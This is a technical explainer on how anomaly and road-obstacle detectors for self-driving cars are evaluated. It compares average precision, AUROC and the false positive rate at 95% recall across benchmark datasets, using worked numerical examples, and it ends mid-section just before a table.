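# Metrics for detecting unknown objects and road obstacles when high recall is required

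## What the detectors produce and what the benchmarks measure

Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of an image that show something outside the classes a vision model learned in training. Its best-studied use is in driving, where the unknown object may be lost cargo, an animal or debris in the car's path. Similar detectors for laser scans score points instead of pixels. Researchers compare detectors on public test sets, mainly by average precision and the false positive rate at 95% recall.

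### From a photograph to flagged pixels

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) shows a road scene with a EUR-pallet, the standard wooden loading platform, in the way of the car. A semantic segmentation model is a neural network that assigns every pixel in an image to one class from a fixed list. The usual list comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in European cities, and has 19 classes, including road, car, person and building, but not pallet. The model therefore gives the pallet whichever class fits best, perhaps "fence" or "road", and may do so with high confidence. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), for example, shows a tiger that a leading model of the time labelled "person". If the model labels the pallet "road", the software that plans the car's path will treat that patch as free to drive on.

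An anomaly detector adds a second output, a score map with one real number for each pixel. A higher number means that the pixel is more likely to be foreign. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) write the detector as a function *s* that maps an image *x*, *H* pixels high and *W* wide, to the score map *s(x)*.

The simplest methods compute the score from the model's own class probabilities. If even the best-fitting class gets only 40%, the pixel is suspicious. PixOOD measures how well each patch of the image fits every known class and subtracts the best fit from one, so a patch scores high only when it fits no known class well. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to run on small onboard computers.

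To turn a score map into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, usually written δ, and the detector flags every pixel that scores above it. On the pallet picture, a decent map will have one patch of high scores on the wood and patches of lower scores elsewhere, such as on a manhole cover and along the edge of a puddle. A high threshold flags only the core of the pallet. Lowering the threshold adds the pallet's edges first and then the manhole cover.

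The last step is to compare the detector's output with a mask in which annotators have labelled each pixel as anomaly or not anomaly. A third label, void, excludes pixels from the count, and some benchmarks count errors only on the road. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of all test images before computing a metric, instead of averaging over images, so an image with a large anomaly contributes more positive pixels than one with a small anomaly.

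### The four counts

Take a picture with one million scored pixels, of which the pallet covers 2,000. At some threshold the invented detector of this example flags 11,880 pixels, and each scored pixel falls into one of four groups:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anomaly** | 1,900 true positives | 100 false negatives | 2,000 |
| **Not anomaly** | 9,980 false positives | 988,020 true negatives | 998,000 |
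| **Total** | 11,880 | 988,120 | 1,000,000 |

A true positive is a pallet pixel that the detector flagged, and a false negative is one that it missed. A false positive is a flagged pixel of ordinary road or background, and a true negative is an ordinary pixel that the detector rightly left alone. Four ratios follow:

- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of anomaly pixels that the detector flagged: 1,900 / 2,000 = 95%.
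- Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous: 1,900 / 11,880 = 16%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-anomalous pixels that the detector wrongly flagged: 9,980 / 998,000 = 1%.
- Prevalence is the share of scored pixels that are truly anomalous: 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2%. It describes the picture and does not change with the detector.

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the same 9,980 errors. These errors make up 1% of the nearly one million ordinary pixels, which is the false positive rate, but 84% of the pixels the detector flagged, which leaves a precision of 16%. The gap between the two error percentages widens as anomalies become rarer.

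Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher δ, the same detector might flag 1,200 pallet pixels and only 600 others. Precision would rise to 67% and the false positive rate would drop to 0.06%, but recall would fall to 60%.

What the annotators were looking for determines which pixels belong in the table's first row. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes anomalies from obstacles. An anomaly is an object that fits none of the classes in the training data, such as a zebra in a field beside the road. A car in a novel colour is not an anomaly, because it is still a car. An obstacle is any object on the drivable surface that the vehicle must not hit, whether or not its class is known. The pallet is therefore both an anomaly and an obstacle, the zebra is only an anomaly, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane is only an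 obstacle.

The term "obstacle" is useful partly because "anomaly" is not sharply defined. It is debatable whether a rickshaw is a kind of car, but a vehicle with a rickshaw in its lane has to stop either way. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" (OoD) where others use "anomalous". Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for odd members of a known class, such as an atypical vehicle, and use OoD for objects of unknown classes.

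### Why a miss and a false alarm do different harm

The 100 missed pixels in the table may not matter if they form the rim of the pallet, because the other 1,900 are enough to make a car slow down. But the car may drive into the pallet if the detector misses it entirely. Road debris also causes accidents for human drivers. It contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research body, cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

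In 2025 Waymo, the ride-hailing company owned by Alphabet, recalled 1,212 driverless cars because their software let them run into chains, gates and similar barriers. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation that cited 16 reports of collisions with such stationary or nearly stationary objects, according to CBS News. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* lists no injuries and attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. The case is therefore not clean evidence about detection alone, since a car can detect a chain and still hit it.

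False alarms can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard for a shadow annoys its passengers and endangers them if another vehicle is following closely. If false alarms are frequent, a human supervisor learns to ignore them. Engineers may also raise the detection threshold to reduce them, which makes the detector more likely to miss a real obstacle, such as a pallet.

Both errors matter, but a missed object is harder to correct than a false alarm. Later stages of the software can discard a false alarm if, for instance, it vanishes in the next frame or a second sensor finds nothing there. If the detector misses an object, those stages have no detection to process unless another sensor picks it up. This is the main reason to set recall at a high level first and then measure how many false alarms result.

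Safety engineers tend to want requirements in this form. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, advise developers to replace vague goals such as "a robust OOD detector" with a measurable target, a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. They also criticise papers that treat recall or accuracy as a level of safety. Safety depends on how an error affects the whole vehicle. A component that works correctly 99% of the time may still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%, and an unfamiliar object may be harmless.

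### The main test sets

Cargo falls off lorries too rarely for researchers to collect enough images by waiting for it to happen, so they have built test sets by placing objects on roads, pasting them into existing pictures or searching large image collections.

Lost and Found (2016) is the oldest dataset in common use. Pinggera and colleagues recorded 37 types of obstacle in 13 street settings and annotated 2,104 frames, 1,068 of them for testing. Obstacles on the road count as positives, but the published results exclude objects lower than 5 cm as non-hazardous. Some of the obstacles are children and bicycles, which also appear in the Cityscapes training data and so are not unknown objects for models trained on it. Later benchmarks therefore use filtered versions of Lost and Found.

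Fishyscapes (2019) has three parts. For FS Static, Blum and colleagues pasted objects foreign to Cityscapes, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, into Cityscapes images, with 30 images for public validation and 1,000 for a hidden test. FS Lost & Found consists of real frames from the older Lost & Found dataset with new labels, 100 for validation and 275 for testing. FS Web was designed to change every three months, using new objects from the internet, to expose methods that had adapted to the fixed sets. In all three, a positive is an object outside the Cityscapes classes.

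SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one track for each of the two targets defined above. RoadAnomaly21 holds 100 test images from the web, each with at least one anomaly, which may appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 holds 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, in which every positive is an obstacle on the road ahead. The obstacles, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, also fall outside the Cityscapes classes, so a pure anomaly detector can take part. Prevalence, calculated from the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues list, is about 14% of scored pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% in RoadObstacle21.

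*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a dataset of crowded traffic with labels for the known classes as well as the anomalies. It contains about 3,400 training images, 980 single test images and 1,140 test frames from short videos, all from Indian roads. The positives are objects outside the 19 known classes that lie on the road or within 2 metres of it, such as tyres, water tanks and deep potholes. They do not include auto-rickshaws, which are outside the 19 classes but common in India.

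STU (2025) uses laser scans instead of photographs. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures the distance to thousands of points around the car, and a detector scores each point. The set has 70 sequences with anomalies, nearly all staged; 51 of them, with 8,022 scans, form the hidden test. Positives are points on dangerous objects that do not occur in the training data. Nekrasov and colleagues score only points within 50 metres of the car and only objects with more than five laser points, so the smallest and most distant hazards do not affect the result. *DriveOSS* (2026), a larger lidar set, followed in October 2026 with 12,661 scans from 33 sequences with anomalies and 19 without.

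### How two metrics became the standard

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera and colleagues plotted recall against the false positive rate over pixels, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They recognised that its main drawback was a bias towards objects that cover large areas of the image, so they also measured the share of each object's pixels that a method had found and set this against the number of false detections per frame. The paper used neither of today's two main metrics.

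For Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues rejected the ROC curve for a different reason. Non-anomalous pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones, so a detector can have an excellent ROC curve even when most of the pixels it flags are errors. The detector in the table has a false positive rate of only 1%, yet about five in six of its flagged pixels are errors. Blum and colleagues instead ranked methods by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Because false positives at high recall also matter for safety, they also reported the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95% (FPR95), a metric already used in earlier work on image classifiers.

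SegmentMeIfYouCan kept both metrics in the same roles, with average precision as the main pixel metric and FPR95 for "the safety point of view". Chan and colleagues added metrics over connected regions so that small obstacles would still affect the score when large ones were present. They also warned that a benchmark score does not guarantee safety, since their images are far from covering every possible anomaly.

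De Martino and colleagues still name average precision and FPR95 as the primary metrics of Lost and Found, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. The ISSU benchmark uses both and adds the reverse of FPR95, which is recall at a 5% false positive rate. *SAFe* (2026), which presents a newer detection method, reports all three on ISSU. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) instead bases its main comparison on the region metrics, on the grounds that any system that uses a detector must settle on one threshold, and neither pixel metric depends on that choice.

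## Average precision and the part of the ranking it rewards

Average precision summarizes a detector's results on a test set in one number without fixing a threshold. It depends only on how the scores rank the pixels, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged.

### Ten pixels in order

Sort ten pixels from the highest anomaly score to the lowest, and suppose that the four true anomaly pixels land at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 10:

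| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anomaly?** | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| **Precision** | 1/1 | 2/2 | | 3/4 | | | | | | 4/10 |

Going down the list is the same as lowering the threshold one pixel at a time. At each anomaly pixel, precision is the number of anomaly pixels found so far divided by the rank. The four values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.4, and their average is 0.79.

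Average precision is thus the mean, over all anomaly pixels, of the precision at each one's rank. If a test set has *P* anomaly pixels and the *k*-th from the top has rank *r*ₖ, the formula is

average precision = (1/*P*) × Σ *k*/*r*ₖ

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the same quantity as a sum over thresholds, multiplying each precision by the rise in recall since the previous threshold. The two forms agree when no two pixels share a score, because recall then rises by 1/*P* at each anomaly pixel and does not change at other pixels.

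When pixels share scores, software packages can give different average precisions. Suppose a useless detector gives all ten pixels the same score. The only threshold has recall 1 and precision 0.4, so the step formula returns 0.4. Some packages instead draw a straight line from an assumed start at recall 0 and precision 1 to that point, and return the area under the line, which is 0.7. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compares ten tools on one set of cell classifications and reports six different results, from 0.416 to 0.684. The step formula generally gave the lowest values and the straight line gave the highest. A detector that gives one score to a whole segment of the image produces many ties, so its average precision is comparable only with results from the same code.

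### What the last 5% of pixels can add

Each anomaly pixel adds at most 1/*P* to average precision, so the lowest-ranked 5% of them add at most 0.05. A detector could place 95% of the anomaly pixels at the very top of the list and the other 5% at the very bottom, and still score 0.95. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, the best result on RoadObstacle21 is 0.951, from RbA. From that score alone, we can hardly rule out that RbA never finds the last 5% of obstacle pixels.

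Those pixels usually add far less than 0.05 to average precision, because precision has dropped by the time the threshold reaches them. Suppose that a detector on RoadObstacle21 reaches the last 5% of obstacle pixels only after flagging 1% of the ordinary road. Precision is then about 23%, as the next calculation shows, and these pixels add about 0.01. Detecting previously missed pixels at that false-positive rate would therefore raise average precision by about as much as the gap between neighbouring entries at the top of the table.

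Lost pixels of this kind occur in practice. On the version of Lost and Found without known classes, Shoeb and colleagues report an average precision of 0.837 for a method labelled LR, the second best of 16. To reach 95% recall, however, LR must flag 100% of the ordinary pixels, so more than 5% of the obstacle pixels must sit at the bottom of its ranking. Average precision does not show whether these pixels are the rims of many obstacles or the whole of several small ones. On RoadObstacle21, LR needs to flag only 0.2% of the ordinary pixels for the same recall, so good performance at high recall on one test set does not guarantee it on another.

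### How prevalence sets precision

Precision follows from three quantities: recall *R*, the false positive rate *F* and prevalence π.

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

The numerator is the share of scored pixels that the detector flags correctly, and the second term of the denominator is the share it flags wrongly. Chan and colleagues report that obstacles cover 0.12% of all image pixels in RoadObstacle21 and the rest of the road covers 39.08%. The remaining pixels are void. At 95% recall, the detector correctly flags 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.114% of the image. At a 1% false positive rate, it wrongly flags another 0.01 × 39.08 = 0.391%. Precision is therefore 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.391), or about 23%.

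This set has 326 ordinary road pixels for every obstacle pixel, so a false positive rate of 1% produces more than three false positives per obstacle pixel. At the same recall, a precision of 50% would require a false positive rate of 0.29%, and a precision of 90% would require about 0.03%.

The same pair of rates gives very different precision on the other test sets:

| Test set | Prevalence | Precision at 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate |
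|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4% | 94% |
| Lost and Found without known classes | 0.78% | 43% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.31% | 23% |
| FS Lost & Found, validation images | 0.28% | 21% |

Recall and the false positive rate do not change with prevalence, because each counts pixels within only one class. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) makes this point for any two-class classifier. Precision does change with prevalence, so average precision, which is an average of precisions, does too.

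Baygin and colleagues used simulated data to isolate the effect of prevalence on average precision. They drew 100 positive and 100 negative scores from two overlapping bell curves, then repeated every negative score 99 times. The separation between the classes stayed the same, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. In a similar comparison, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reports an average precision of 0.918 at 50% prevalence and 0.463 at 5%.

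*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) evaluates one real detector on three pools of data, in which positives made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the total. The detector's precision on the last pool was 0.183. The formula above gives 0.177 for that pool's rates, while averaging the precision from the first two pools, as if it were a fixed property of the detector, gives 0.955.

Chan and colleagues tested the simplest anomaly score, one based on the highest class probability, on both of their road-scene datasets. Its average precision is higher on RoadAnomaly21 (0.280) than on RoadObstacle21 (0.157), even though reaching 95% recall means flagging 72.0% of the ordinary pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and only 16.6% in RoadObstacle21. Average precision alone would therefore give the wrong idea of where the score separates anomalies from ordinary pixels better. The datasets differ in scenes and objects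 as well as prevalence, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

A single average precision result can be compared with that of a random ranking, which is close to the prevalence. In small samples it is higher. With one positive and one negative, for example, the two possible orders give 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. With millions of pixels, the difference is negligible. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports that in MVTec AD, a set of photographs for industrial inspection, 73% of the test images but only 3.3% of the pixels are anomalous. Random scores would therefore give an average precision of about 0.73 for ranking whole images and about 0.03 for ranking pixels.

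In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of correcting average precision for prevalence on three simulated classifiers. They subtracted the prevalence, divided by it, and rescaled between the random and the perfect result. None of these removed the effect of prevalence, because the amount average precision drops as positives become rarer depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, notes that a perfect ranking scores 1 at any prevalence. An imperfect ranking loses more the rarer the positives are. The safest use of average precision is to compare detectors on the same pixels and to state the prevalence beside the result.

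### AUROC and the case against it

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the main alternative to average precision for summarising all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. The ten pixels above form 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The anomaly pixels at ranks 1 and 2 each outrank all six ordinary pixels, the one at rank 4 outranks five, and the one at rank 10 outranks none, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Random scores give 0.5 at any prevalence of anomalies. In the simulation by Baygin and colleagues, AUROC stayed at 0.866 while average precision fell sharply.

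Blum and colleagues left AUROC out of Fishyscapes because it ignores how rare anomalies are, and most benchmarks for road scenes did the same. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) preferred average precision in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* because obstacles typically cover less than 2% of the road surface. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) also deliberately omits AUROC from its benchmark.

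Arithmetic supports the complaint. An AUROC of 0.992 is close to the maximum of 1, but it means that an obstacle pixel ranks, on average, below 0.8% of the road pixels. With 326 road pixels per obstacle pixel, 0.8% of the road is 2.6 times the area of all the obstacles together.

Published AUROC values are also compressed near the top of the scale. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists two older detectors, ODIN and Mask2Anomaly, with AUROC values of 0.992 and 0.991 on RoadObstacle21. Their average precision is 0.478 and 0.933, respectively. These figures need some caution because the same table gives Mask2Anomaly an AUROC of 0.997 on RoadAnomaly21 and a false positive rate of 14.6% at 95% recall. Those two values cannot both be correct for the same set of pixels. If 5% of the anomaly pixels rank below 14.6% of the ordinary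 ones, AUROC cannot exceed 0.993. The table may mix results from different runs or image sets.

### McDermott's reply: costs should decide, not imbalance

The preference for average precision on unbalanced data extends far beyond road scenes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that assert this preference, 167 of them without a citation. Richardson and colleagues trace the idea to a remark in a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who noted, as an intuition they did not test, that many extra false positives barely change the false positive rate when negatives are plentiful.

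McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim on mathematical grounds. Their Theorem 1 writes both metrics as penalties for false positives. Let *t* run over the scores of the anomaly pixels, let *F*(*t*) be the false positive rate at threshold *t*, and let *q*(*t*) be the share of all pixels that the detector flags there. Then

AUROC = 1 − mean of *F*(*t*)

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of *F*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)

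The only differences are the fixed factor 1 − π and the division by *q*(*t*). Near the top of the ranking, the detector has flagged very little, so *q* is small and each false positive counts heavily. This extra weight disappears as *q* approaches 1 near the bottom.

In the ten-pixel example, the AUROC penalty is 1/6 for the anomaly pixel at rank 4, which has one of the six ordinary pixels above it, and 1 for the anomaly pixel at rank 10, which has all six above it. The penalty for the bad miss at rank 10 is therefore six times the penalty for the slight one at rank 4. For average precision, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.6, a ratio of only 2.4.

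In Theorem 2, McDermott and colleagues consider the effect of correcting mistakes in a ranking. They define a mistake as a positive directly below a negative, and they correct it by swapping the two. Every correction raises AUROC by the same amount, but average precision rises more when the pair has higher scores. In the ten-pixel list, swapping either ranks 3 and 4 or ranks 9 and 10 raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75. The upper swap raises average precision from 0.79 to 0.85, while the lower one raises it only to 0.80.

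A further theorem extends this to data with two groups, one of which has far fewer positives. If the scores in that group are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of cases scored 0.3 are positive, the correction that raises average precision most will almost certainly be in the other group. McDermott and colleagues simulated groups with 5% and 1% positives and repeatedly made whichever correction most improved the chosen metric. Optimising average precision favoured the 5% group, while optimising AUROC improved both about equally. On four real datasets about people, results were mixed when the groups had similar proportions of positives, and the bias towards the group with more positives grew as the proportions diverged. Road images vary in a similar way, since a frame with a large, nearby obstacle has many more positive pixels than one with a small, distant obstacle. It is uncertain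 whether the result carries over to them, because most anomaly scores are not calibrated probabilities.

From these results, McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on the consequences of each kind of error. Average precision suits a search for drug candidates, where only the top few go on to an expensive trial and a false positive wastes money. For early cancer screening they recommend AUROC, because the threshold will be low and corrections near the top of the ranking won't change which patients are missed. They do not object to reporting both metrics.

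Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view from medical statistics in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it measures how well a model separates two groups and was never meant to express how serious errors are. Average precision ignores true negatives, and so mixes rarity with the seriousness of errors, which is a separate matter.

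### The two metrics applied to obstacle detection

Missing an obstacle, like missing a cancer in screening, can cause serious harm, and on this point McDermott and colleagues are right. Suppose two hypothetical detectors are tested on data with the same proportions of obstacle and road pixels as RoadObstacle21. Detector A ranks 90% of the obstacle pixels above all ordinary road pixels and the other 10% below them all. Detector B mistakes puddles for obstacles, so it ranks 1% of the ordinary road pixels above every obstacle pixel and the rest below.

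| | Average precision | AUROC | Ordinary road flagged at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |
| **Detector B** | 0.13 | 0.99 | 1% |

A has a much higher average precision than B, but it cannot find the last 10% of obstacle pixels at any usable threshold. B finds all of them with a fixed level of false alarms, which later stages of the software may be able to filter out. B is the better starting point if the system must miss almost nothing.

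Blum and colleagues are right that the number of false positives at high recall matters and that AUROC makes it hard to see. Suppose an engineer corrects the scores of most puddles, so that only 0.1% of the road still outranks the obstacles. AUROC rises only from 0.990 to 0.999, while precision at full recall rises from 23% to 75%. The first version flags more than three false pixels for each true one, and the second flags one false pixel for every three true ones, so a car that brakes for false alarms would behave very differently with the two.

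McDermott and colleagues would answer that AUROC still ranks the two versions correctly, and that how high the score is doesn't matter when the aim is to pick the better model. That is true for choosing between detectors, but an engineer deciding whether a detector is good enough to use also needs the number of false alarms, and calculating that requires the prevalence of obstacles on real roads.

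The ROC curve still reflects the false alarms, since for a given dataset each of its points corresponds to exactly one point on the precision-recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) acknowledge this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, even though they favor the former plot. Reducing the ROC curve to a single area obscures the false alarms. Richardson and colleagues propose measuring only the part of the ROC area below a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%, which keeps the result independent of prevalence. On RoadObstacle21, a 10% limit would still admit 33 false pixels for every obstacle pixel, so the limit would need to be much stricter. A strict limit also shifts the emphasis back to the pixels that are easiest to find.

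Van Calster and colleagues oppose such partial areas, including those that count only high recall. They write that a requirement to find at least 90% of cancers, though it sounds reasonable, can imply very different thresholds depending on the prevalence and the false positive rate, so it does not by itself balance the harms. The same objection applies to a recall target for road obstacles, which needs to be justified by the consequences of misses and false alarms.

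AUROC is also less suited to high recall than the comparison with cancer screening suggests. By Theorem 2, it weights all corrections equally, whereas a system that must miss almost nothing should give the most weight to corrections at low scores. AUROC is also an average over all anomaly pixels, so the lowest-ranked 5% of them can change it by at most 0.05, the same limit as for average precision. If a detector reaches those pixels at a false positive rate of 1% on RoadObstacle21, they add 0.0495 to AUROC but only about 0.01 to average precision. With either metric, a gain elsewhere in the ranking can hide the loss of these pixels, so a recall requirement calls for a metric measured at the required recall, such as FPR95.

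## The false positive rate at 95% recall

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. Lower values are better. It is measured at a single point on the ROC curve, so the detector's behaviour at other thresholds does not affect it.

### How to compute it

The calculation pools the scored pixels of all test images, without the void ones, and takes three steps:

1. Sort the anomaly pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
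2. Go down the list to the pixel that completes 95% of them, and take its score as the threshold.
3. Count the ordinary pixels that score at least as high, and divide by the number of all ordinary pixels.

For the earlier pallet of 2,000 pixels, the threshold is the score of the 1,900th, and FPR95 is 1%.

A random ranking has a false positive rate of about 95%, because a threshold that catches 95% of the anomaly pixels also catches about 95% of the other pixels. A detector that gives every pixel the same score gets 100%. The prevalence of anomaly pixels does not affect the metric, and neither does the scale of the scores, since each detector gets its own threshold. However, setting that threshold requires the labels of the test images, and such labels are not available to a car on a real road.

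On RoadObstacle21, where everything outside the road is void, a detector could flag every building and tree without any change in its FPR95.

### Papers that swap the two classes

Some papers on whole-image detection use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that some papers treat anomalous images as the positive class, others treat normal images as positive, and some never state their choice. If normal images are positive, 95% recall means the detector accepts 95% of them as normal, and a false positive is an anomalous image that the detector misses.

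Suppose a detector sorts 100 anomalous and 100 normal images from the highest anomaly score to the lowest:

| Rank | Images |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | 40 anomalous |
| 41–46 | 6 normal |
| 47–106 | 60 anomalous |
| 107–200 | 94 normal |

If anomalous images are the positives, the detector has to flag 95 of the 100. The threshold then falls within the block of 60 anomalous images, and the six normal images above it are false positives, so FPR95 is 6%. If normal images are the positives, the detector has to accept 95 of the 100. Only 94 of them score below the block, so the threshold has to move above the block to accept one more. All 60 anomalous images in the block become false positives, and FPR95 is 60%.

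Real detectors show such gaps too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN with ordinary photographs as normal images and pictures of house numbers as anomalies. When ODIN accepted 95% of the photographs, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers, which is its FPR95 if normal images are the positives. At a lower threshold, ODIN wrongly flagged 19.6% of the photographs and still missed 17.0% of the house numbers. Its FPR95 with anomalies as the positives must therefore be above 19.6%, but it could be far from 50.9%.

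The road benchmarks treat anomalies as positives, and FPR95 has that meaning from here on.

### A small change can move it from 0 to 100%

If a detector ranks 950 of 1,000 anomaly pixels above all ordinary pixels and the other 50 below them, it reaches 95% recall without any false positives, so FPR95 is 0. If it ranks 940 above and 60 below, it cannot reach 95% recall without also flagging every ordinary pixel, so FPR95 is 100%. Between these two cases, average precision falls only from 0.95 to 0.94 at RoadObstacle21's ratio of ordinary to anomaly pixels.

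Average precision compares the two rankings more fairly here, because they are almost equally good overall and equally poor at detecting their last anomaly pixels. An FPR95 of 100% shows that more than 5% of the anomaly pixels are at the bottom of the ranking, but not how many more. For LR, the method that reached 100% on Lost and Found, the average precision of 0.837 means that this share is at most about 16%.

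FPR95 and AUROC also rank some detectors differently on laser scans. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compares detectors on the validation scans of STU. A network called MinkNet, with an extra output for void objects, has an AUROC of 0.702 and an FPR95 of 100%. The same network with the RbA score has a better FPR95, 92%, even though its AUROC of 0.539 is hardly better than chance.

Tied scores can raise the false positive rate at 95% recall to 100%. If more than 5% of the anomaly pixels share the lowest possible score, the threshold has to drop to that score to reach 95% recall, and the detector then flags every pixel.

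Post-processing can also give anomaly pixels the lowest scores. *SAFe* uses a text-prompted segmentation model to outline all road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, then gives those areas the lowest score in the image. This removes many false alarms, but any obstacle pixel inside the outlined road also gets the lowest score and counts toward the 5% of anomaly pixels that can be missed at 95% recall.

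That may explain a result on FS Lost & Found. The raw scores had an average precision of 0.604 and an FPR95 of 2.5%. Averaging the scores within segments changed these to 0.772 and 6.7%, and the text-prompted step changed them to 0.813 and 11.0%. But the text-prompted step lowered FPR95 for two other detectors on the same images. According to *SAFe*, the gain in average precision offsets the higher FPR95. For a system that must miss almost nothing, the trade-off looks poor, since precision at 95% recall falls from about 10% to about 2%.

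### 95% of the pixels is not 95% of the objects

Suppose a test set contains one pallet of 9,600 pixels and twenty stones of 20 pixels each. The anomalies cover 10,000 pixels, so 95% recall requires detecting 9,500 of them. A detector can reach that number on the pallet alone, finding one of the 21 objects and missing every stone.

FPR95 pools the pixels of all images, so a pallet close to the camera in one frame can make up for missed distant stones in twenty others. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* criticises both FPR95 and average precision for favouring large obstacles, although each obstacle is equally important to detect.

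A detector can miss many whole obstacles in a real test set and still reach 95% recall, because recall is measured over pixels. Obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels in the 327 images of RoadObstacle21, so 5% of their total area is about 2% of one image. Chan and colleagues count 388 separate obstacle regions with an average size of 0.10% of an image. A detector could therefore miss about 20 regions of average size, or nearly 200 regions a tenth as large. The standard deviation of the sizes is two and a half times the average, so the set probably has many small regions and a few very large ones.

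A detector can also find every object and still fall short of 95% pixel recall. An obstacle 40 pixels wide and 40 high has 1,600 pixels, and 156 of them, almost 10%, are in its outermost ring. If the detector misses this ring on every such obstacle, recall is only about 90%. Reaching 95% then requires a lower threshold, and any road pixels that this adds raise FPR95, even though a car could stop in time without detecting the ring.

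### Where FPR95 and average precision disagree

In the first results on RoadObstacle21, from 2021, the two standard metrics rank road inpainting and image resynthesis in opposite orders. Road inpainting erases patches of the road, fills them with plausible road surface and compares the result with the original. Image resynthesis regenerates the whole image from the predicted classes and compares that with the original. Chan and colleagues report an average precision of 0.526 and an FPR95 of 47.1% for inpainting, against 0.372 and 4.7% for resynthesis. Of the 11 methods compared, inpainting ranks third by average precision and ninth by FPR95.

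The highest F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at any threshold is 0.675 for inpainting and 0.388 for resynthesis, so inpainting is much better for an application that can accept many missed pixels. At 95% recall, however, inpainting wrongly flags about 160 road pixels for each obstacle pixel it finds. Resynthesis wrongly flags about 16, which is still a precision of only 6%.

The same pattern appears on another test set, so it is unlikely to be specific to the RoadObstacle21 images. On Lost and Found without known classes, inpainting has the highest average precision of the 11 methods, 0.830, but ranks eighth by FPR95, at 35.7%. Even the simplest score, based on the highest class probability, has a slightly lower FPR95, at 33.2%.

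Newer detectors produce similar conflicts between metrics. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds an object detector that draws boxes around suspicious objects, then sets separate thresholds inside and outside the boxes. Combining this method with RbA improved FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 but worsened average precision. On RoadObstacle21, both improved.

Zhang and colleagues' detector, ReinSeg, adds camera images to LIDO, an earlier detector that uses only laser scans. LIDO's own parameters normally stay fixed during ReinSeg's training. When Zhang and colleagues let training change these parameters too, average precision rose, but FPR95 increased almost fivefold. According to them, LIDO's anomaly score relies on how the features of the known classes are arranged, and the extra training disturbed that arrangement.

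The table lists these cases and one from PANIC, the benchmark of *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation*. The brackets give average precision and then FPR95.

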